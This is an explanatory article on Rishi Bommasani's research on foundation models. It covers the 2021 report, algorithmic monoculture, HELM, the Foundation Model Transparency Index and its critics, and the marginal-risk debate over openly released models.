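# Rishi Bommasani on foundation model transparency, openness and governance

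## Who is Rishi Bommasani, and what is a foundation model?

Rishi Bommasani is a computer scientist at Stanford University who studies how AI affects society and how governments and companies might manage it. He was the first author of a 2021 report that introduced the term "foundation model" for the large, reusable models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since then he has studied how much the makers of these models disclose, the risks of releasing models openly, and the law that applies to them. He did nearly all of this work with co-authors, sometimes dozens of them.

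Bommasani studied mathematics and computer science at Cornell from 2016 and stayed for a master's degree, working on language processing with Claire Cardie. He then took a PhD at Stanford under Percy Liang and Dan Jurafsky and helped build the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models. He is now a senior research scholar at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). He also chaired part of the work on the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers and was lead author of a California report on AI policy. In a 2025 Stanford HAI interview, *Fostering Effective Policy for a Brave New AI World*, he describes a shift since 2020 from studying how to build and evaluate AI to studying how to govern it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a nonprofit that will study AI progress and how institutions adapt to it.

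### The 2021 report

Bommasani made his name with *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a report that more than 100 people from ten Stanford departments worked on. It defines a foundation model as one that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many different tasks. The training usually relies on self-supervision, in which the model learns from exercises made from the data itself. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, for example, learned by guessing words that its makers had blanked out of sentences. Because nobody has to label anything, the training data can grow very large. Adaptation may mean further training on a narrow task (fine-tuning) or just a written instruction (a prompt).

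The developer is the company or group that builds the model. EU law calls the developer a provider. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer keeps the training data and code secret.

The report bases its argument on two ideas, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that training produces behaviour that nobody designed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could take on a new task from a description alone, which OpenAI had neither trained it to do nor expected. Homogenization means that more and more applications use the same methods. Classical machine learning let programmers reuse one learning algorithm across many problems, deep learning let them reuse a network design, and foundation models let them reuse the trained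 model itself. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adapted from a few models such as BERT.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" warns that a flaw in a shared model reaches every application built on it, just as an improvement does, and that nobody can say beforehand where those flaws are, because nobody designed the model's abilities piece by piece.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, surveyed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were a "mirage" caused by all-or-nothing scoring, and that performance improved smoothly with size under measures that gave partial credit.

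### The quarrel over the name

Much of the early criticism was about the word "foundation". At the centre's first workshop, Jitendra Malik, an AI researcher at Berkeley, called the term "horribly wrong", according to press coverage that Slashdot reposted. In *Response on "Foundation Models"*, Malik (2021) then objected in writing to the suggestion that such models could be the foundation for AI research as a whole. He accepted the practice of training a big general model and fine-tuning it, which his own group had done for object detection in 2014. In his view, intelligence develops from perceiving and acting in a physical world, and he called large language models "castles in the air" because they lack that grounding. He also thought that universities should pursue a range of approaches and leave the current paradigm to the big companies.

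Other critics suspected that the term was branding. Tech Brew (2021) quoted Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute as saying that Stanford had "renamed something that already had a name", namely large language models. Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, pointed out that the approach was not new either. This was not really in dispute, since the report itself dates the underlying techniques back decades and attributes the novelty to their scale and reach.

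Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, explained the choice of name. "Large language model" left out models of images, code or proteins, and "pretrained model" suggested that everything important happened after the first round of training. The centre considered "inframodel", "polymodel" and "pluripotent model", among others, and held a tournament, which "foundation model" won. The name was meant to suggest something unfinished that others build on and that may well be shaky. They avoided "foundational" because it would have implied that the models supply the principles of AI. They also acknowledged that a new name might obscure existing criticism of language models, though they hoped it would make that criticism more pressing.

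This answers Whittaker better than it answers Malik. The class is wider than language models, but two of the three examples of grounding that Bommasani and Liang offer are models trained on captioned images and on videos with transcripts, which is not the same as acting in a physical world. The third, PIGLeT, comes closer, since it joins a language model to a neural model of physical dynamics. But its grounding comes from the added model, which fits Malik's complaint that a language model has none of its own. Malik's claim that language models had shown their power only in "narrow" settings is out of date, given the range of work people now do with them, but the choice of name does not settle his separate argument about what intelligence requires.

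Policymakers adopted the term, though less uniformly than Bommasani suggests. He told Stanford HAI that it became central to both the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. He is right about the order, which was signed in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025. It set reporting duties for "dual-use foundation models". The European Parliament's 2023 draft of the Act had rules for "foundation models", but the final Act of 2024 uses "general-purpose AI models", which is close to a name that Bommasani and his co-authors had rejected. The Act's definition does mention "self-supervision at scale", a phrase from the 2021 report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, defines "foundation model" and applies to the largest such models.

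### When every system fails the same person

The 2021 report warned that systems built on the same model would share its flaws. Bommasani has returned three times to the empirical question of whether this harms people.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, took the term "monoculture" from farming to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They showed that this can make the group's decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate for any one member acting alone. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, shifted the focus from the decision-makers to the people they make decisions about. They also widened algorithmic monoculture to include systems built from the same parts, such as the same training data or foundation model.

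Their measure is a ratio. If *k* systems have failure rates *f*₁ to *f*ₖ, then

ratio = (share of people whom all *k* systems fail) ÷ (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₖ)

The denominator is the share one would expect if the systems failed independently. If three systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would be expected to overlap for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of people. If all three actually fail the same 2%, the ratio is 20. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance.

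The 2022 experiments partly supported the idea. In the first set, the team trained models to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether respondents to a US census survey had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from one sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Overall error rates were nearly identical, but sharing a sample generally left more people whom every model got wrong. The pattern had exceptions and weakened as the samples grew. In the census data, it was also much clearer for individuals than for racial groups, where the ratio stayed close to 1, so an audit that only compared groups would have missed it.

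The second set tested foundation models. The team used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text, to build classifiers that spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. These classifiers failed together *less* often than ones trained from scratch, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The results for RoBERTa, a language model, came closer to the prediction. Failures overlapped most when the team left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. But a method that leaves 99.92% of the model's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as fine-tuning, which can change them all. The amount that systems share evidently doesn't fully explain how often they fail together. The models were small by present standards, and the experiments didn't involve real decisions about people's jobs or loans.

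Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, moved on to commercial products, with Toups and Bommasani as equal first authors. They drew on an existing audit of nine systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, which had run them on eleven datasets each year from 2020 to 2022. Three systems read emotions in faces, three recognised spoken commands and three judged the sentiment of a text. On every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than independence would predict. Applying the 2022 ratio to four of the datasets gives the following:

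| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Expected joint failure | Observed joint failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI (sentiment) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| FLUENT (speech) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 |

The ratio needs careful reading because FLUENT, in the last row, has by far the highest ratio but by far the fewest people failed by all three systems. Joint failures can never exceed the best system's failures, so the ratio's maximum rises steeply as systems get more accurate. The raw rates are easier to compare. In all four rows, the other two systems share somewhat more than half of the best system's mistakes.

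Improving individual products did little for the cases that every system got wrong. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's sentiment tool cut its error rate on the WAIMAI dataset by about 2.5 percentage points. It corrected 78 cases that all three systems had got wrong, but began to get 78 others wrong that its two rivals already did, so the number of shared failures did not change. Across all the improvements the team examined, about 10% were on cases that every other system failed, although such cases made up 27% of the potential improvements.

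It is less clear why the failures overlap. Some examples are harder than others, and joint failures rose with disagreement among human labellers. But difficulty alone would explain the overlap only if it were rather extreme, with about a quarter of the examples some 3.5 times as hard as average. Shared training data or foundation models might explain the rest, but Toups and colleagues could not test this because the companies had disclosed so little about their systems.

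People have this problem too. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists made the same mistakes more often than two AI models did. The models failed together at a rate 8.2 points above what independent errors would produce for the darkest skin and 1.5 points below it for the lightest, while the doctors showed no significant difference by skin tone. The comparison covered only two models and two doctors, so it is little more than a reason to look further.

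The largest and most recent test, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), uses records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which had applicants play short online games and recommended some of them based on how they played. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations from the vendor's models. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8% would have produced about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendations.

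The researchers compare this with an experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections in that experiment were roughly independent, which the researchers take as a sign that the excess may be distinctive to centralised screening. The comparison seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest, because Kline and colleagues made their fictional applicants equally appealing by design. Real applicants differ, and employers with nothing in common may still all reject a weak one. The researchers' own simulation is more persuasive. They had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and at least 52 models would have recommended each applicant, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable everywhere. Yet the researchers estimate that people would have to apply to 25 positions to be nearly sure of one recommendation, compared with 10 if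 decisions were independent.

The hiring data also showed racial disparities that the overall figures hid. US guidelines call for scrutiny when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most selected group. Across all employers combined, the vendor's models met that threshold, recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. But in about 11% of the individual positions with enough data, the rate for Black applicants fell below the threshold, and 26% of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives this as 26% of Black *applicants*, but the paper's figure for applicants is 31%.) Jurafsky, a co-author, told Stanford University (2026) that the team does not know what causes the disparities.

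None of this involves foundation models. The pymetrics models were narrow classifiers that the vendor trained for each client. The hiring study is good evidence that the same people can be rejected repeatedly when employers rely on one vendor, but it does not show whether building on one foundation model has the same effect.

### From building models to testing them

In the winter of 2020–21, a Stanford group set out to reproduce GPT-3, with the smaller GPT-2 as a warm-up. Bommasani, who joined partway through, told Potts and Yu (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that the warm-up alone took six or seven months. Training runs began to crash at a size about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, and published papers hardly mentioned the tricks companies used to prevent this. In 2025 he told Stanford HAI that the capital required had made it hard for universities to build cutting-edge models.

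Testing other people's models was more feasible, and the 2021 report had given a reason to do it, since nobody could yet say how good foundation models were. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) appeared in November 2022, with Liang, Bommasani and Tony Lee as joint first authors. The team tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions and summarising news. Where possible, they scored each model on accuracy, calibration (whether its confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 18% of those scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. HELM raised the average to 96%.

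Its rankings are now out of date. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which ranked as the most accurate model, went out of service in January 2024. The Stanford group kept the framework and moved to newer leaderboards, including HELM Lite in 2023 and HELM Capabilities in 2025.

In December 2022 Bommasani explained why he cares about this work in *Evaluation for Change*, a sole-authored essay. He argues that evaluation shapes research as well as measuring its results. Researchers who adopt a benchmark work to do well on it, so the people who design a popular one help decide where the field goes. On this view, an evaluation succeeds when it brings about the change its designers wanted, and a technically excellent test that nobody uses has failed. He suspected that evaluation was losing influence to other forces in language research, and he asked who acquires this kind of power and what makes it legitimate.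 The following year he and his colleagues launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they disclose.

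## How much do AI companies disclose, and can disclosure be scored?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives an AI company one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses about its main model. Bommasani has helped lead all three editions, published in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025, and shared first authorship of the first two with Kevin Klyman. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), he said that companies were becoming less transparent. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was an example from that year. It left out the model's size, its hardware and how the company assembled the training data.

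### How the Index works

The team starts with the indicators, which are yes-or-no questions in three domains. Upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power (usually called compute). Model indicators cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and downstream indicators cover its distribution and use. For the latest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, wrote 34 upstream, 30 model and 36 downstream indicators. Here is one from each domain:

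| Domain | Indicator | What earns the point | Companies that met it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Compute usage for final training run | Stating how much computation the run took | 2 of 13 |
| Model | Capabilities taxonomy | Listing the abilities the developer specifically aimed for in the later stages of training | 7 of 13 |
| Downstream | Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | Publishing which uses the company allows, limits and forbids | 13 of 13 |

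The team then approaches companies with prominent models (23 companies in 2025), and each company that takes part picks a flagship model for scoring. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that a company could choose its best-documented model instead of its most important one.

For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information themselves. Since 2024 they have asked companies to answer all 100 questions in a report, which the team then publishes. Bommasani and his colleagues had argued for such reports, modeled on those that social media companies issue about content moderation, in a separate 2024 paper, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*. In 2025 the team also wrote up six companies that had not filed a report, with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude. For five of the six, the agent found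 more information that the researchers had missed than vice versa, but the researchers still had to check everything because some of what it found was irrelevant.

Two team members score each answer independently and discuss any disagreements. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions. The companies then see their scores and can contest them and supply more information. This stage raised the 2025 scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19. A score therefore partly reflects how much work a company is willing to put into the process.

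### What companies publish and what they keep back

The full report on the first edition, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, covered ten companies. The later editions changed both the list of companies and the way the team gathered information:

| Edition | Companies | Source of information | Mean | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
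| 2023 | 10 | The team's search of public material | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 |
| 2024 | 14 | Companies' own reports | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint entry), 85 | Adept, 33 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, the team's research on six | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

No 2026 edition appears to have been released by early December 2026, but a narrower review came out in May. For that review, the nonprofit Partnership on AI examined more than 150 documents to see how well 13 developers report on the use and effects of their models, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

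Much of the jump in 2024 came from the new reporting method. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which raised the mean score by 14.2 points. AI21 Labs gained 50 points for the same model that the team had scored six months earlier, while OpenAI gained one point for GPT-4. Some of the new information was rather thin. Scores on data labour rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies said they had used no outside workers to create data.

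In 2025 the companies averaged only 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, 26% for compute, 25% for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers who uses a model and in which products. Eight of the 13 earned no points on data properties, such as the size of the dataset and the languages in it. Only IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, said what their models had cost to build. IBM reported about $10 million for Granite 3 8B, and Writer reported $7–8 million. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model.

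Companies were more willing to publish test results, but mostly for their models' abilities. Twelve of the 13 reported such tests, while only four reported tests of risks when they released their model. None disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a good result comes from the model having already seen the answers.

Companies have reason to keep quiet about data because of copyright lawsuits, and about compute because of competition. Wan and colleagues argue that these pressures cannot explain everything, because IBM earned every upstream point while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. They conclude that disclosure is largely a matter of choice. This is partly right, but IBM is a weak guide to what OpenAI or Google would lose by disclosing more. Its model was cheap by the standards of the leading developers, and its business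 customers want to know what they are buying. Google told the team that compute figures, combined with other details, could help competitors work out its methods.

Developers that release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose much else. The five developers with open flagship models averaged 50 points in 2025, against about 35 for the eight with closed ones. Most of that gap is due to IBM, without which the open group averages about 39. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, probably the best-known open developers, scored 26, 32 and 31. Weights do not show what data went into a model, who labelled it or what those workers earned. Open developers may also know less about how people use their models, since anyone can run a downloaded copy without telling them.

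### Did transparency fall by 17 points?

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, reports that the mean fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. The university's announcement was Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). However, only nine companies appear in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
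| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| **Mean** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

The other 11 points of the fall come from changes to the list of companies. The five that left had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

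Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret, because the questions changed too, and a company's score could move even if it disclosed exactly as much as before. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were reworked versions of old ones and only nine stayed the same. Several became stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but now has to list the ones it deliberately trained for. A few became easier, such as the one for energy use, where a company that rents its computers can now earn the point by saying that it does not have the figure and naming the firm that does.

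Reporting makes a difference as well. All nine companies filed reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the team wrote theirs. The mean for the seven that filed both times fell by only 1.9 points. That figure probably understates the change, since declining to file a report can itself be a way of disclosing less. (Anthropic is a less clear case, because its staff discussed the team's draft at length.)

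Some companies disclose less than they used to. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4, and Mistral's flagship model went from open to closed. The share of companies that agreed to file reports also dropped, from 14 of the 19 that the team approached in 2024 to 7 of 23 in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined.

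There is fairly good evidence that Meta, OpenAI and Mistral became less open about their flagship models, while IBM and Writer became more open. The evidence does not establish a 17-point decline across the industry. The six companies in all three editions averaged about 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025, so their average was still higher than in 2023, though the changes in method affect that comparison too.

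### EleutherAI's objections

Eight days after the Index launched, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) published a detailed critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, on the blog of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds open language models. They argued that the Index measured how well companies document their products rather than how transparent they are.

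Much of the critique concerns BLOOM-Z, an open multilingual model from BigScience, a large research collaboration. The Stanford team had given it 53 as Hugging Face's entry. The critics said that more than ten of the questions, such as how many people the model affects or how users can appeal against a ban, made no sense for a research model that people download and run themselves. They also found mistakes, including a point deducted for not saying who owned the computers that trained BLOOM-Z, although the paper linked from its documentation did say so. In their own scoring, they gave it 85.

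That number should be read with some caution. The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had. Some of their corrections address factual errors, but others reflect disagreements about what should count, such as their view that the model's licence should count as a policy on permitted users. Their comparison with GPT-4 is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, yet GPT-4 still received half the points for "methods" and "model basics".

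The critics also argued more generally that transparency is useful because it helps people achieve other goals, such as holding a company to account. They warned that if researchers add up 100 kinds of disclosure without asking what each is for, companies can treat the total as a target and hire staff to write documents that satisfy the checklist but reveal little. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones or research groups.

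The Stanford team does not appear to have published a separate reply, but the critique quotes from its correspondence. The team said that a developer could earn the privacy points by stating that it did not store or sell user data. It also said that releasing weights helped on six indicators. The critics replied that GPT-4 had earned five of those six even though OpenAI had not released its weights.

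Later editions met several of these objections. Once companies filed their own reports, the team was less likely to overlook something in a linked paper. In the 2024 edition, Hugging Face and its partners came first with 85 points for StarCoder, another open model, so open projects can score well under this format. The 2025 edition gave OpenAI no points for basic information about its model o3. It also reported how much companies' responses had changed the scores, as the critics had asked. It added indicators about the companies themselves, such as how they organise the staff who build their models. This comes close to accepting the critics' description of the Index as a measure of companies. Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, was one of three outside researchers who reviewed the 2025 indicators.

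The worry about checklists remains, because in 2025 companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, while those that left the writing to the team averaged 25. Part of the gap seems to reflect a real difference in transparency, since the first group also did better on six indicators that require something public, such as released weights or a change log (4.6 points against 3.5). Wan and colleagues also observe that nearly all of IBM's answers copied the format of the team's examples. Those answers did contain facts that few other companies reveal, including the cost of the model, but the copying suggests that the 60-point gap between IBM and OpenAI partly reflects effort put into reporting.

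Open weights still earn only one point in 100, and Bommasani himself has now supported the argument about purpose. He and Klyman wrote *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* with eight others (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper says it is unclear what effect each of the Index's original data indicators is meant to have, such as protecting privacy or copyright.

### Can anyone check the answers?

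Shen and colleagues describe three "disclosure fallacies" in laws that require companies to describe their training data. The first is a gap between a law's purpose and what it requires companies to publish. For example, a novelist who wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book learns little from a statement that the data includes copyrighted works. She would need a way to look up whether the data includes her book, and none of the policies the paper examines requires one.

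The second gap is in enforcement, which the paper illustrates with food labels, a model that advocates of AI transparency often cite. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped these checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

The third gap is between disclosure and change in behaviour. When US law began to require labels for sesame, an allergen, some food makers listed it more widely because they were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for leaving it out. AI developers could similarly list thousands of unranked data sources, or use a phrase like "publicly available online content". Even an honest and complete list may not help customers if every good model relies on the same kind of data.

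AI companies' statements about their data are hard to check. A model can retain a text without ever reproducing it, so a failure to extract a book does not show that the book was absent from the training data. Even a word-for-word match does not prove that a passage was in the training data, because models sometimes complete passages they were not trained on. Questioning a model also cannot reveal what its data workers earned or whether people consented to the use of their data. This limits the Index as well, because its scorers judge whether a company has answered the question, and for many upstream indicators they have little means of telling whether the answer is true. Wan and colleagues themselves say that outsiders can hardly estimate what a model cost, so outsiders can hardly check IBM's figure of $10 million.

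Claims about how a model behaves are easier to test, if the company lets people try. In 2024 Shayne Longpre, Bommasani and others proposed a safe harbor, under which companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing systems in good faith. Without such a promise, a researcher who probes a model for dangerous behaviour may be breaking the company's terms of use. A 2025 paper by many of the same people, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, called for standard flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs, and a way to warn other developers whose models may have the same flaw.

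The 2025 Index turned part of this agenda into indicators. Its seven indicators on monitoring after release include whether a company publishes its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, runs a public bug bounty (rewards for people who report flaws) and explains how outsiders can report problems. IBM earned all seven points, Writer six, and OpenAI and AI21 Labs five each. Five companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, said how outside researchers could get free credits to use their models. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned no points for monitoring, so none met the Index's standard for a public safe harbor policy.

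## Do openly released models add risk, and what should be done about it?

Since 2023 Bommasani has argued that the debate over open models should be about marginal risk, meaning the risk a technology adds compared with existing tools. A model that gives out facts about a deadly virus, for example, is less alarming if the same facts are on Wikipedia.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, contributed equally. Several of the 23 other authors worked for Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other organisations with a stake in open models.

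### What changes when anyone can download a model

The paper names five properties that set open models apart. More people can access them. Users can customise them more deeply, and can even train away the safety behaviour the developer put in. Users can also run the models on their own machines without sending data to anyone. The developer can't recall a model once copies are out, and usually can't see what people do with it. Meta lost control of its LLaMA models in March 2023, when the weights leaked soon after it offered them to researchers under a non-commercial licence.

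The same properties produce the benefits of open models. Hospitals and banks can use a model on confidential records without handing them to a company like OpenAI, as Bommasani pointed out in Tech Brew's *Stanford researcher sees finance, medicine benefiting from open-source AI* (2024). Scientists can study a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Businesses can decide which outputs a model may produce. Kapoor and Bommasani also expect more competition and less algorithmic monoculture, because models adapted in different ways should fail in different ways.

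Some of these benefits are better established than others. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the economic gains are largely undocumented and that open models are unlikely to make the chip market less concentrated. The monoculture claim is a conjecture, and Bommasani's own 2022 experiments suggest that deeper customisation may not help much. Kapoor and colleagues also cite open developers' lead in the first Transparency Index, but by 2025 most of that lead came from IBM.

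### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modelling in computer security. One of their two worked examples is software that searches other software for security flaws:

1. Identify the threat. Lone hackers, small groups or governments could use a model to find flaws to exploit.
2. Establish the existing risk. Attackers have long had automated tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. They also need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
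3. Establish the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report bugs and layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose the whole system.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The team knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model for this. Closed models might not be much safer, since a request to find flaws in some code could come from an attacker or from the programmer who wants to fix it. When the team tried one flawed piece of code on ChatGPT and on Meta's open Llama 2, both spotted the problem.
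5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Language models help defenders too, and defenders have better access to their own systems.
6. State the assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep their lead in tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically tip the balance towards attackers.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low at the time. For the other example, sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found considerable marginal risk and few good defences. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, remove its filters and run it on a laptop or even a phone.

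They then used the six steps to grade seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse:

| Misuse studied | Steps fully covered | Partly covered | Missing | Evidence of marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing emails | 1 | 2 | 3 | None |
| Cyberattacks (malware) | 0 | 3 | 3 | None |
| Disinformation | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Biological weapons | 1 | 1 | 4 | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | 2 | 4 | 0 | Partial |
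| Non-consensual intimate images | 1 | 3 | 2 | Partial |
| Child sexual abuse material | 6 | 0 | 0 | Clear |

The biological study, for example, did not compare the information a model provided with what was already online. Two other studies from early 2024 made that comparison and found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet.

The table shows that in early 2024 people were making confident claims about open models with very little evidence of how much risk those models add. That is a problem both for people who wanted to restrict open models and for people who wanted to call them safe. The grades don't show that the risks are small, and Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that an incomplete score does not mean a study is wrong. The cybersecurity study, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), is a broad assessment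 of open release and its alternatives, and the grade covers only its discussion of malware.

### Rules that fall hardest on open developers

The policy brief *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and eight colleagues, 2023) argues that a legal rule can treat open and closed models alike on paper and still do more damage to open ones. A peer-reviewed version with the same title, published in *Science* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), makes the same argument.

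The clearest case is a law that makes developers liable for harm that others do with their models. A company with a closed model can watch for abuse and cut off the user, but an open developer can't, and would also be liable for versions of the model that strangers have altered. Duties to mark AI-generated content cause similar trouble, because a watermark in a language model's output may not survive fine-tuning and the developer can't make users keep it. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a blog post about the brief, warned that such duties would amount to a de facto ban on open models.

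Bommasani gave Tech Brew the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to trace an AI system's actions back to the underlying model. Such tracing would take a degree of surveillance incompatible with open release, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*.

Copyright also puts developers that publish their training data at a disadvantage, because they are easier to sue than competitors that used the same material without disclosing it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that mandatory disclosure might help in some cases, since it would remove the advantage of secrecy.

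The brief instead proposes acting further downstream, where misuse causes harm. For instance, governments can require companies that sell DNA to check their customers, and social media platforms can limit the spread of disinformation. The brief also points out that requiring licences for the most expensive models would miss the image generators behind most of the documented abuse, because those are cheap to train.

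This is a good argument against careless drafting, but it doesn't show that the burden is unfair. Open developers struggle to comply because they can't monitor or withdraw their models, which is also why misuse is hard to stop. Some extra burden may be justified where the harm is as well documented as it is for intimate images. Bommasani's position allows for this, since he told Tech Brew that a greater burden on open models needs a justification and that he expected targeted measures against such images.

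### From workshop to Washington

The brief drew on a workshop that the team organised in September 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models*, Mitchell Baker of Mozilla said there that nobody had settled liability even for ordinary closed-source software. The following month, President Biden issued an executive order directing the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report on open models. Bommasani, Kapoor and Klyman led a joint Stanford-Princeton comment to the agency.

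NTIA's 2024 report took a position close to that of Bommasani and his colleagues. He told Tech Brew that it "very much talks about marginal risk", recognises many benefits of openness and recommends monitoring the risks for now instead of taking strong action. He agreed, and added that all developers should probably have to meet some transparency requirements. The team clearly helped to supply the report's vocabulary, but it is harder to tell whether they changed its outcome, since the agency heard from many others.

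Bommasani had earlier put more emphasis on control before release. In 2022 he, Percy Liang, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich called for community norms on how developers release foundation models, with a review board to help decide who should get access. The two positions are compatible, since a board could use the marginal risk framework. But developers would have to justify access to the board beforehand, whereas the later work puts the burden mostly on critics to justify restrictions.

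### Can a permanent decision wait for evidence?

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can undo an open release. Releasing a dangerous model is therefore harder to correct than withholding a safe one, which the developer can still release later. Their framework has no step that accounts for this difference. It also doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet, two limits they acknowledge.

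The choice of baseline is another difficulty. If assessors compare every new model with the ones already available, each may add very little risk while the total keeps growing. If each of ten releases is 10% more useful to an attacker than the last, the tenth is about 2.6 times as useful as the starting point. The framework allows, but doesn't require, assessors to also compare each model with those available on a fixed date.

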